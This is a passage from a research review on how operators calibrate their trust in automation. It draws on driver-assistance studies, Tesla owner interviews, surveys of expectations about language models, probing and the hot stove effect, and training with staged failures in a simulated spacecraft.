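With four voices, trust fell reliably only in the living room, while with one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues count any change in trust in the other rooms as system-wide trust, so they conclude that separate voices make trust more component-specific. But by Lee and See's standard, the students with one voice had the better resolution. They rated the perfect rooms 44 points above the faulty one, compared with 18 points for the students with four voices. Seeing the living room fail may have helped them recognize how good the other rooms were, provided they thought of all four as comparable.

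Lopez and colleagues consider whether these students were simply calibrating their trust, but object that the other rooms' reliability had not changed. That objection is weak, because an operator's trust should change as she gets more evidence about a machine, even if the machine stays the same. It is unclear why the students with four voices did not adjust their trust in the same way after the same number of trials. The number of voices had no reliable effect on how often students used the automation. Both groups used it less for the faulty room, so their behaviour was component-specific even where their ratings seemed not to be.

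Workload and time may explain why the early plant studies differ from most later ones. Lopez and colleagues note that studies that find system-wide trust often give people a second task or a time limit, which leaves little attention for tracking separate components. Only three of the studies they discuss ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. If time is the reason, operators may first judge the machine as a whole and then judge its components separately as they learn, which would fit the reversed order in Muir and Moray's results. But the studies also differ in their tasks, and no experiment has followed the same operators from their first hour to their tenth to see whether their trust becomes more specific.

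### Limits that drivers read about and limits they meet

Operators can also learn where a system fails from its developers, who discover failures during testing. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) suggests giving users descriptions of how the system performs on particular groups of cases. Beggiato and Krems tested the effect of such information on drivers in a 2013 simulator study. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on adaptive cruise control, reports the study in detail.

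The study gave 51 drivers one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. One group read a correct account of its limits, another read an idealised account that left out the problems they would meet, and a third read about additional problems that never occurred. All drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. The researchers asked the drivers what they thought the system could do, to assess their mental models, or working ideas of how the system behaves. They also gave the drivers a visual task throughout. A driver who expects trouble should neglect this task to look at the road, so the researchers used it to measure whether drivers recognised a risky situation.

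The correctly informed drivers did less of the visual task when the system was approaching one of its limits. Drivers given the idealised account did so only after they had experienced the problem once, but then they did it in similar situations on later drives. Their behaviour suggests that one failure was enough to start making their trust situation-specific. The worker took much longer to learn about Marvin's small circles, perhaps because drivers already have ideas about which traffic situations are difficult and don't have to search through arbitrary shapes and colours.

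By the end, all three groups' understanding had moved towards the correct description, but their trust had not converged. Trust rose steadily among drivers who had read the correct account and also rose, from a lower start, among those warned of imaginary problems. Among drivers who had to discover the limits for themselves, trust fell steadily as they learned where the system failed, and it did not recover. The correctly informed drivers met the same failures but, as with the drivers warned about glare, failures they expected did little harm to their trust. An unexpected failure may lead drivers to suspect other problems that nobody has mentioned.

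Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people who have no evidence about a machine commonly assume it is perfect. If so, an idealised description would be especially risky, because it would confirm what drivers already believe. Not everyone makes this assumption, though. The students with the voice assistants rated perfectly reliable lights at only about 46 out of 100.

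Limits that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. For the group warned about imaginary problems, this was partly a correction, but by the second drive those drivers were already less alert to such situations. In a related on-road study by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, drivers also tended to forget real limits that they had read about in the owner's manual but did not encounter. Their trust in the system had become stable while they lost part of what they knew about it.

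A driver can easily go months without meeting a rare situation that the system can't handle. If the situation arises on one trip in 200, a driver who makes two trips a day has a 37% chance of not meeting it in her first 100 days. Each trip without it makes the warning about it seem less relevant, though the system is still just as certain to fail when it arises. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* therefore recommends that cars remind drivers of the system's limits from time to time, for instance on the dashboard display.

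A driver's mental model may affect what she does in an emergency more than her trust does. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) tested 26 people in an emergency. For those who used adaptive cruise control, their mental model influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their level of trust did not. A sample this small could easily have missed an effect of trust. Still, the result makes sense if a driver's general opinion of the car is a poor guide to whether she expects trouble at a particular moment. According to Mohammad and colleagues (2026), surveys and studies of everyday driving show that many drivers overestimate what their assistance functions can do or overlook them altogether.

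### From one success to an untried task

Most machines are used in more situations than any one operator will see, so operators mostly have to use the few cases they know to guess where a machine will fail. The worker who generalized from small red circles to all small circles was doing this, as is an officer who expects an autopilot to handle a following sea because it has handled crosswinds. Such guesses matter even more with large language models, which people use for a very wide range of tasks.

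Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind these guesses the human generalization function. It describes how someone's belief that a model will answer question x correctly changes after she has seen its answer to a different question, x′. They then show why it matters for how well a model performs in use, which they define as

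Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

An ordinary test fixes the questions in advance, but in real use people choose questions they think the model can answer, so the mix of questions depends on their opinion of the model. A model that scores better on the test can therefore do worse in use if it leads people to ask more questions that it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user may realise that the first model is only good for arithmetic. When she sees the second solve a multivariable calculus problem, she may conclude that it can do all of mathematics. If she then asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, she gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. She would have asked the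 first model only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it would have answered them all correctly.

Whether this leaves her worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, since 200 minus 100 is 100. If mistakes do less harm than that, the second model is better despite the misunderstanding, and if they do more, the first is better.

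To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and literature. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough that BERT, a fairly small language model, could predict them from the wording of the questions. Vafa and colleagues then used these predictions to compare models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but the largest models did worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers made people too confident in them.

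People's caution about unrelated questions seems to conflict with the gauge experiments, in which distrust spread to every aid. Similarity may explain the difference, since eight gauges with eight aids look alike, whereas a question about physics and one about Japanese literature do not. If so, people generalise selectively, according to what looks similar to them, which need not be what is similar for the machine.

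The same reasoning works well for judging people. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost always do single-variable calculus, because she had to learn it first. Human skills build on each other in known ways, so success at a hard task is good evidence that a person can do easier ones, and failure at an easy task is a bad sign for harder ones. A machine that acquired its abilities differently may lack these links. If it does, an operator who assumes them will leave the machine unwatched on tasks that seem easy because it has done harder ones. She will also reject it for hard tasks that it does well because she once saw it fail at something simple. The harsh reaction to failures on easy tasks that Madhavan and others found would add to this mistaken rejection.

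The survey is limited as evidence about experienced operators because respondents judged unnamed, hypothetical models after seeing a single answer, and the questions were like those in an exam. Results about particular models from 2024 or earlier are also weak evidence about current ones, which may make different errors, and an update can change where a model fails. The survey does establish people's initial expectations. The results from Marvin's workers suggest that people can unlearn a mistaken idea of where a system fails when feedback is quick, the error pattern is simple and they have a reason to care. There is little evidence yet on how well they do this when the pattern is more complicated. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared how different patterns of AI error affect people's understanding of a system.

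## When do operators probe a system, and what does a probe tell them?

Operators probe a system when they use it at least partly to learn how it behaves. For example, a driver who wants to know how her lane centring copes with rain might try it on a quiet road on a wet afternoon, rather than wait until she happens to be driving in rain. Probes are hard to count because most of them are also ordinary trips. They matter because operators can learn what many machines do only by relying on those machines.

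### How distrust preserves itself

A driver who steers round a bend by hand learns nothing about how the car's automated steering would have handled it. Likewise, autopilots and pump controllers usually leave no record of what they would have done while a person was in control. An operator who distrusts such a system therefore collects less evidence about it than one who trusts it, which is why the warier colleague in Lee and See's pump example stayed wary. A diagnostic aid, by contrast, produces a diagnosis whether or not the doctor follows it, so if she later learns what was wrong with the patient, she can check the aid's diagnosis as well as her own.

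Researchers who study learning call choosing what has worked best so far exploitation, and trying something less certain to learn about it exploration. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that learners who repeat what has succeeded become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

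The bias can arise without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lane centring handles 90% of a certain kind of bend, and that 100 drivers each try it on three such bends. Each driver takes the share of successes she saw as her estimate, and keeps using the function only if it managed all three. After three bends, the drivers' estimates average 90%. About 73 drivers saw three successes and expect 100%, but further bends bring their estimates down to 90%. The other 27 saw at least one failure and now steer by hand, so their estimates stay at an average of 63%. In the long run, the average for all 100 drivers falls to about 83%.

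In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell attributes the bias to learners correcting their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the theory to people who use an option less after a bad result but don't give it up entirely. A driver who tries lane centring once a month will eventually revise a low opinion of it, but she will be too pessimistic for most of that time. *Hot Stove Effect*, his page on this research, lists a 2005 paper that applies experience sampling to impressions of other people, so the problem is not limited to machines.

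According to Denrell and March, the bias is strongest against risky and novel options, and new automation is often both. The bias weakens when people adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably, but they then also persist with options that really are poor. A driver who has forgotten last month's failure will give her car a second chance whether or not it is dependable. A driver who deliberately probes the car also gives it a second chance, but she chooses the place and is ready to take over.

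The hot stove effect cannot explain all lasting distrust. The four disbelievers in Guo and Yang's drone experiment worked with the drones for 100 trials and still reported very low trust, so their distrust did not come from a lack of evidence.

### What five trials are worth

Suppose an operator does not know how well an automatic controller restarts a plant after a shutdown. It succeeds either 95% or 60% of the time, and she thinks the two equally likely. A successful restart is worth 1 unit to her, a failed one is worth −4, and restarting by hand is worth 0.2. Relying on the controller is therefore worth 0.75 per restart if its success rate is 95% (0.95 − 4 × 0.05) and −1 if it is 60% (0.6 − 4 × 0.4). The average is about −0.13, which is less than 0.2, so without more evidence she should restart by hand, but then she will never get more evidence about the controller.

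She could instead run five supervised trials. Each takes 0.5 units more effort than working by hand, because she has to watch closely and step in if the restart goes wrong. The table shows what she could conclude from them.

| Successes in five trials | Chance with a good controller | Chance with a poor controller | Probability that it is good | Better choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 8% | 91% | Rely on it |
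| 4 | 20% | 26% | 44% | Work by hand |
| 3 or fewer | 2% | 66% | 3% | Work by hand |

Relying on the controller is worthwhile only if it is more than about 69% likely to be good, so she should switch to it only if all five trials succeed. The chance of that is 42.6%. Each later restart is then worth about 0.59, which is 0.39 more than working by hand, or 19.5 more over the next 50 restarts. Multiplied by the 42.6% chance, this makes the trials worth about 8.3. She gives up 2.5 to run them, so she gains 5.8 on average by probing.

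The gain depends on how often she will use what she learns. Each future restart adds about 0.17 to the value of the trials, so they are worthwhile only if there will be more than 15. They are not worthwhile for someone covering a colleague's shift for a day. Running fewer trials offers little advantage. Two trials bring a benefit of only 1.6 against a loss of 1.0, because even two successes would leave the operator barely confident enough to rely on the controller.

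The trials can mislead her in both directions. A poor controller passes all five 8% of the time. If she then relies on it, she will soon find out, because it will fail on two restarts in five. A good controller fails at least one trial 23% of the time, and if she then goes back to working by hand for good, she will never discover her mistake. After a single failure in the five, three more successes in a row would be enough to make relying on the controller worthwhile, so there is a case for repeating a probe that a system has narrowly failed.

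### What makes a probe informative

Successes on easy tasks, like a partner's small favours, are weak evidence. If a good controller managed 99% of restarts and a poor one 97%, five successes would raise the probability that the controller is good from 50% to only 53%, compared with 91% in the table. A restart so hard that any controller would fail is also uninformative. An operator learns most by testing near where she suspects the error boundary lies, so a driver learns more from trying lane centring where the markings have faded than where they are fresh or completely worn away.

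A probe can also separate causes that occur together in ordinary use. If lane centring failed on a wet bend at night, the driver cannot tell whether the rain, the dark or the bend caused the failure. Ordinary driving might take months to separate them, but she could instead drive the same bend on a dry night and again on a wet afternoon.

The operator also has to be able to see the result of a probe. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. Depending on the condition, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how far participants would then go along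 with the adviser.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed advisers with a perfect record 67% of the time and advisers that had always been wrong 21% of the time. When they did not see it, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the adviser's record had made no difference without the answers. Four conversations were therefore enough for people to tell a good adviser from a bad one, but only if they learned the answers.

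The questions were hard to check by other means. A preliminary group of 90 students answered 47% correctly on average, slightly worse than guessing. Participants could probably have judged an adviser better on questions they knew the answers to, and users often test AI tools with such questions.

A driver who takes over from the automation doesn't see what the car would have done. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla owners about when they switch off the car's driver assistance. One driver said that on left turns across oncoming traffic, he could wait to see how the car would take a gap, but was "sometimes... just not willing to find out". Another pointed out that after stepping in, you cannot know whether the car would have completed the turn. If a driver takes over on 20 of 100 turns and the car completes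 the other 80, its unaided success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. A driver who counts every takeover as a failure will estimate 80% and may end up using the automation too little.

The longer a driver waits before taking over from automated steering, the more she learns about it and the less time she has to recover. She therefore needs to probe it where she can recover safely. On an empty road at low speed, she can let a mistake develop far enough to recognise it, but with a truck in the next lane, she has to act as soon as a movement of the wheel seems wrong.

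### Owners who test their cars

The same 103 interviews are the best source on how often drivers probe. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues conducted them online between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each, and reported them in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). All the owners had Autopilot, which Tesla designed for motorways, and 82% also had FSD Beta, an unfinished system that extended automated driving to other roads. Both were Level 2 systems, so the driver had to supervise them constantly.

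Forty-eight of the 103 drivers had used Autopilot in conditions for which Tesla had not designed it, such as city streets, roundabouts and unmarked roads. At most 48 were therefore probing it in this way, because only some of them wanted to test the system, while others trusted it too much or did not know its limits. One driver had been using it on ordinary streets without realising that it was meant for motorways. Nine drivers had changed their routes when using FSD Beta because they wanted to contribute to its development.

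Updates prompted some of the clearest probes. One driver tested each new version of FSD Beta on the same stretches of road. If it did something very bad on a stretch a few times, he stopped using it there until the next update, then tried again. This routine is a good defence against the hot stove effect, because he retests each new version instead of letting a bad result put him off for good. Using the same stretches also makes versions easier to compare, although he learns little about other roads. Another driver saw no point in repeating a drive before an update, since he expected the same result. This makes sense for a failure that always happens in the same place, but not for one that happens occasionally.

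Other drivers stayed distrustful for longer. One stopped using Autopilot for about a month after it braked from 80 to 40 miles an hour on a clear road. After several episodes of sudden braking, another used it only when nobody was near. Some avoided FSD Beta on unfamiliar roads. One of them said it might cope in crowded city traffic, but that he had not tested it there enough to feel comfortable.

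These drivers' reports also suggest that probing can be demanding. Twenty-five said that FSD Beta increased their workload, and 19 said that it increased their stress. One counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. Drivers often switched it off when they were tired or in a hurry, so they mostly used it when they were fresh. Their record of catching its mistakes might therefore not hold when they are tired, although what they learned about the car still would.

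Owners in general probably don't probe this much. The interviewers recruited through Tesla clubs and online forums, 91% of the sample were men, 30% were engineers, and Tesla had picked its FSD Beta users partly for their high safety scores. But the interviewers did not ask specifically about testing, so some drivers may have tested the system without mentioning it.

Some Tesla owners still learned by trying things after FSD left beta. Between March and July 2024, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera interviewed 17 people who had used FSD for at least six months (*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Fifteen of them used it for at least 90% of their driving. The interviewees described little formal instruction and learned largely from other users, though one said he had learned by just letting the car drive. Another felt he had to start building trust again after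 every update. Some practised disengaging the system to make sure they were comfortable taking control, which tested them as much as the car.

One of the 17 had driven through certain junctions about a hundred times. He said the car took them the same way 98 times and then did something different "out of the blue." A short probe would probably have missed this. If a car goes wrong on 2% of passes, five trials will show no problem 90% of the time, and a driver would need about 150 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Five trials can distinguish a 95% success rate from a 60% one, but not 98% from 100%.

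### Safety drivers and military testers

Companies that develop automated cars employ safety drivers to supervise the cars on the road. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Chu and colleagues found in a 2023 interview study of 26 safety drivers that the drivers often intervened instead of letting a test run its course. They braked or steered in anticipation, took over early and relied on what colleagues told them about the car's weaknesses. This protects everyone on the road, but the sociologist Jack Stilgoe has argued that such workarounds conceal design flaws from manufacturers and regulators and make the technology look more reliable than it is.

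Military test programmes try to separate finding a system's limits from depending on it. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, recommend using simulation to find the conditions in which a system works safely, and then running operational tests within them. They want operators to take part because a test without them cannot show how they will use the system. They also want operators to have enough time with the system for trust to develop, starting with small or low-risk tasks and taking on its functions one by one. This gradual approach might also stop a failure in one function from lowering trust in the rest. The simulation need not look realistic if it exercises the decisions in question. These recommendations do not establish how often operators in such programmes actually try out a system's limits.

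### Trying out AI tools

People who use large language models can probe them more easily, by typing a question and reading the answer in seconds. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied what users call vibe-testing, which means trying a model on their own prompts and judging the results by personal criteria. Of the 51 volunteers who answered their survey, 82% had done it. The most common methods were giving the model tasks from their own work and comparing two models side by side. Respondents also used deliberately ambiguous prompts, repeated a prompt to see whether the answer stayed the same, and reused favourite test prompts on each new model.

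The 82% is a poor guide to users in general, because Itzhak and colleagues recruited through posts on sites such as X and Reddit. Of the respondents, 92% used AI tools every day and only 6% were non-technical. Many of the tests were also meant to show which model someone preferred rather than where a model fails. Still, correctness was the most popular criterion, chosen by 92%.

The result of such a test depends heavily on the prompt and the criteria. Itzhak and colleagues automated the process by having language models rewrite coding problems to suit an imagined user and then judge the answers from that user's point of view. For an imagined beginner, one model of a pair won 3% of the comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the rewritten ones. Rewriting the problems without a particular user in mind made almost no difference. The judges were also models, so the exact figures matter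 less than the reversal. A user who borrows someone else's test prompt may learn which model suits that person rather than themselves.

Researchers who use AI tools seem to probe them continually. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a think-aloud study of 15 researchers, 11 had to rebuild their trust by checking the output again and again, rather than developing a settled general trust. One participant compared the statistical rigour of an AI tool's plots with that of plots from his own earlier projects. Participants also tended to use the tools only for low-stakes tasks. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), one participant found it easier to trust a chat system when it confirmed what he had already worked out.

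A user who checks a tool against what she already knows sees the result at once. But if she is wrong, she will accept an answer that repeats her mistake and may reject a correct one. She also wants the tool mainly for questions she cannot answer, and a correct answer on a familiar subject is evidence about an unfamiliar one only if the two are similarly difficult for the tool. Vafa and colleagues showed that people can misjudge this.

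People may also stop testing too soon. In interviews for *fAIlureNotes* (2023), the interviewers asked ten designers, researchers and product managers to explore the capabilities and limitations of an object-recognition model, imagining that they would use it in a language-learning app. Each tried between three and ten images. If a model fails on one image in ten, someone who tries three will see no failure 73% of the time, and someone who tries ten will see none 35% of the time. The sessions lasted about an hour and covered other topics, so people designing a real product would presumably test more.

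With AI advisers, the hot stove effect may matter less than its opposite, continuing to rely on a bad tool. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues tended to rely on the AI heavily in early conversations, and relied on it less only after they saw evidence that it was wrong. Someone who starts out relying on a tool is already giving it a chance, so she needs a probe to discover that it is bad.

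### The case against probing in live operation

An operator weighing up a probe may ignore the harm it could do to other people. In the restart example, she would lose about 1.6 units on average over five unwatched trials, compared with 2.5 over five supervised ones. If she could read the results from a log afterwards, she would have reason to skip the supervision. But more than one trial in five fails, and if each failure does other people more than about 0.8 units of harm, the supervised trials lead to a smaller total loss.

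When a driver probes a system on a public road, the other people there have not agreed to take part. Critics called Tesla's FSD Beta an experiment on public roads, and its unsafe behaviour led California's Department of Motor Vehicles to reassess the trial. Tesla warned users that the system might do the wrong thing at the worst time. A difficult junction is an informative place to test such a car, but a driver who tests it there exposes cyclists and other drivers to its mistakes.

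The trials may also differ from the situations that follow. Razin and Alexander describe the Patriot, an American missile defence system with an autonomous mode under human oversight. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the army had tested it in a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft made tens of thousands of flights during the war, many with features the tests had not included. The Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

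Razin and Alexander argue that confidence from earlier successes contributed to both errors. The operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the attacks, but they had learned in training to trust the system and not to question it. Many other things went wrong, so we cannot tell from this case how much confidence contributed. Nine intercepted missiles were good evidence that the system could intercept missiles, although a system that misses one in four would still hit nine in a row about 8% of the time. They were hardly evidence that it could recognise a friendly aircraft.

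Even a representative test can leave people too confident. After five successes in five trials, the operator in the example should expect the controller to succeed on about 92% of later restarts, so four failures in the next 50 would be normal. But the operator could easily conclude that the controller works and stop watching. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 24 participants met an adviser that had been right four times and then argued for a wrong answer. It persuaded them more often than chance would explain. They had reason to follow it, since its record was perfect and they felt unsure about the last question, but its four correct answers had made them easier to mislead on the fifth. Passing a test would be even more misleading if the system behaved differently under test.

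These are better reasons to probe somewhere safer than to avoid probing altogether. A driver who never tests her car's limits may still reach them, perhaps at night while distracted. One of the drivers interviewed by Mukherjee and colleagues said that taking over became less frightening after a few times, because he knew what to expect. Trainers can stage failures to give operators the same familiarity. Operators can also learn a lot in a simulator, an empty car park or a low-stakes task, provided it includes the conditions that might make the system fail.

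Operators can also learn from other people's probes. Ten of the 17 FSD users named YouTube as a source of information, and one had learned partly by watching other drivers test the system. Watching puts nobody else at risk and can warn a driver about problems she might not meet for years. But people have more reason to post a near miss or an impressive drive than an uneventful one, so the videos are better evidence of what a car can do than of how often it does it. The videos may also show a different software version from the one in her car.

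## Does meeting failures in training improve the judgement?

Trainers can prepare operators for failures by warning them that the automation sometimes goes wrong, by describing the situations in which it does, or by letting them practise with automation that fails. Practice takes hours in a simulator, so it is worthwhile only if it does something a one-sentence warning cannot. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared warnings with practice in a series of experiments on a simulated spacecraft.

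### A spacecraft with a diagnostic aid

AutoCAMS simulates a life-support system that automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature within limits until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests how to deal with it. The operator decides whether to accept the diagnosis.

The operator can check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. AutoCAMS hides each reading until she clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds, so the experimenters know which readings she opened. If confirming a diagnosis takes four readings and she opens two, she has done half the checking. She has to fit this checking around two other tasks, recording one reading every minute and clicking on a symbol whenever it appears.

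Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this task in an experiment with 24 people. During training, one group received some wrong diagnoses from AFIRA, while the other only heard that it might fail. In the test afterwards, the first group checked AFIRA's advice more thoroughly, although some under-checking remained.

It is less clear that the practice stopped people from following bad advice. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of people, or five of the 24, followed a wrong diagnosis. Practice that increases checking should also prevent errors, since those who followed the wrong diagnosis had generally checked less, but five errors are too few to show this. If the two groups were equally large, chance alone would split the errors at least as unevenly as four to one nearly a third of the time.

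### Practice with one kind of failure

AFIRA can also fail by giving no alarm when a fault occurs. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether practice with such misses helps, and whether it also protects against wrong diagnoses. They told all the participants, who were engineering students, that AFIRA could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, AFIRA then missed two of the ten faults in training. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. For the other half, AFIRA detected and correctly diagnosed all ten faults.

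The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. The results cover 23 students, because one had not followed the instructions.

| In the test | Warned only | Warned and met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Did not catch the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not catch the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
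| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little to protect people from the first fault the automation missed. Four in five of those who had only the warning missed it too, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had also practised. Everyone received the warning, so the experiment did not test whether it was better than no warning. By the second such fault the groups hardly differed, because the warning-only group had learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Practice therefore matters most where the first real failure could do serious harm, or where the operator might never find out that it had happened.

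Practice with missed faults did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it, but the practice had not changed how people checked diagnoses. Conversely, in a 2006 conference paper that Bahner and colleagues summarize, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch the system more while AFIRA reported no fault.

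Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell found a similar limit in a larger experiment with a longer gap between training and test. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process. The automation was fully reliable for some, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone met both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accepting wrong diagnoses. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

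The students' judgement may have been quite reasonable, even though the training did not transfer. Those who trained with missed faults had seen AFIRA diagnose eight faults correctly in training and another eleven in the test before it made its one wrong diagnosis. Nineteen correct diagnoses out of nineteen are good evidence that a diagnosis can be trusted, whatever they suggest about the alarm. Bahner and colleagues regard the result as a sign of high functional specificity, which calibrated trust requires. They conclude that training should include failures of each automated function.

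Their result conflicts with Muir and Moray's, in which distrust spread from one function of a component to another, possibly because Muir and Moray's finding was based on what people said about their trust, while the AutoCAMS experiments recorded what people looked at. Similarly, the students with the voice assistants reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room, even when their trust ratings for other rooms changed. An operator may therefore trust a whole machine less after one failure but still check only the part that failed.

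### Do staged failures create too much distrust?

When trainers stage failures, the automation usually fails more often than it will in real use. AFIRA missed one fault in five during training, which would be unacceptable in an installed alarm. Operators who expected the same failure rate at work might refuse to use a system that hardly ever fails, or waste time checking it.

Manzey and colleagues provide the best evidence on this objection, from an experiment with 88 engineering students. In this version, AFIRA carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. Half the students met a wrong diagnosis on the first fault of the session. AFIRA then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end. The other half saw only correct diagnoses until that last one. All the students had practised finding faults by hand, passed a test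 and heard a warning to cross-check AFIRA, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey.

At the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not met a failure (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%). With so few errors, the true reduction could be from about 3 to 29 percentage points. The number of correct diagnoses before the last failure, 5 or 20, made no clear difference.

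The early failure lowered trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it among students in the longer sessions. But checking did not decline as trust recovered. Over the session, those who had met the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and they took no reliably longer to decide. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell also found that the differences in trust created by their training disappeared during the test. At least over a few hours, people who meet staged failures seem to keep checking the machine even after their trust in it recovers.

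That is reassuring about distrust, but more checking is not always better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a diagnosis takes 20 seconds and following a wrong one wastes an hour. Checking every diagnosis then saves time only if more than one in 180 is wrong. If the real rate is one in 1,000, an operator spends about five and a half hours checking for every hour saved. The same habit would be well worth the time if a wrong diagnosis could kill the crew. The students faced failures far more often than one in 1,000, so the experiments show that practice prevents errors when failures are fairly common, but not that it teaches people how often to check.

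Trainers can reduce this problem by keeping staged failures rare and telling operators the real rate. A single wrong diagnosis changed students' checking in the 88-student experiment, so trainers may not need a long run of failures. But none of the experiments described here compared different failure rates in training, so it is hard to say how few failures would be enough.

Explaining a failure probably limits the loss of trust as well, as it seemed to do for the drivers whom Kraus et al. told about glare. The operator also learns when to check, whereas from the failure alone she would learn only that checking is sometimes necessary. But an operator who is told only about glare may watch for nothing else, so trainers who know of several causes should stage failures from more than one.

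Realism is harder to assess because the experiments did not vary it. The students had to find each failure using the same readings they would need later, which probably matters more than whether the screen looks like a spacecraft's. But their situation was artificial in that they knew they were in an experiment and had reason to expect something to go wrong. Manzey and colleagues also acknowledge that effects which develop over months and years at work had only a few hours to develop in their laboratory.

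### When looking is not enough

More checking cannot help an operator who looks at a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 students who followed AFIRA's last wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what they had seen, four of the five could not describe the readings correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA and followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings they had used.

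Staged failures might help here too, if they teach people to expect readings that may disagree with the aid. A trainer could also ask operators to work out what each reading should be before opening it. In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer on the readings that contradicted it, while those who missed it went through them at their usual pace. Trainers could use the time an operator spends on contradictory readings to tell whether the operator is thinking about them, which the number of clicks does not show.

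Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. If "prevent" means eliminate, the later experiment supports their conclusion, since two people who had already met a failure still followed the last wrong diagnosis. But a fall from 20% to 5% would be valuable in most control rooms. Practice with a machine that always works also differs from practice with one that fails, and may well make complacency worse.

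### Training drivers

Drivers have less time than AutoCAMS operators to check what the automation is doing, so they need to know beforehand where it is likely to fail. The closest comparison of description and experience is a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems. After meeting a limit once, drivers learned to watch for it, but they also had a lasting fall in trust that well-informed drivers did not. The drivers met the limits during ordinary simulated trips, not as part of a training programme.

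Miller (2022), in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation with*, proposed an experiment to test such a programme directly. One group would practise only routine driving with an unfamiliar assistance system, while another would also meet ice, snow, sudden obstacles and system failures. About a month later, both groups would drive through routine and extreme situations, some familiar and some new. The delay would show how much drivers forget, and the new situations would show whether practice with one failure helps with a similar one. Miller hypothesises that the wider training will improve drivers' trust, their understanding of the system and their driving.

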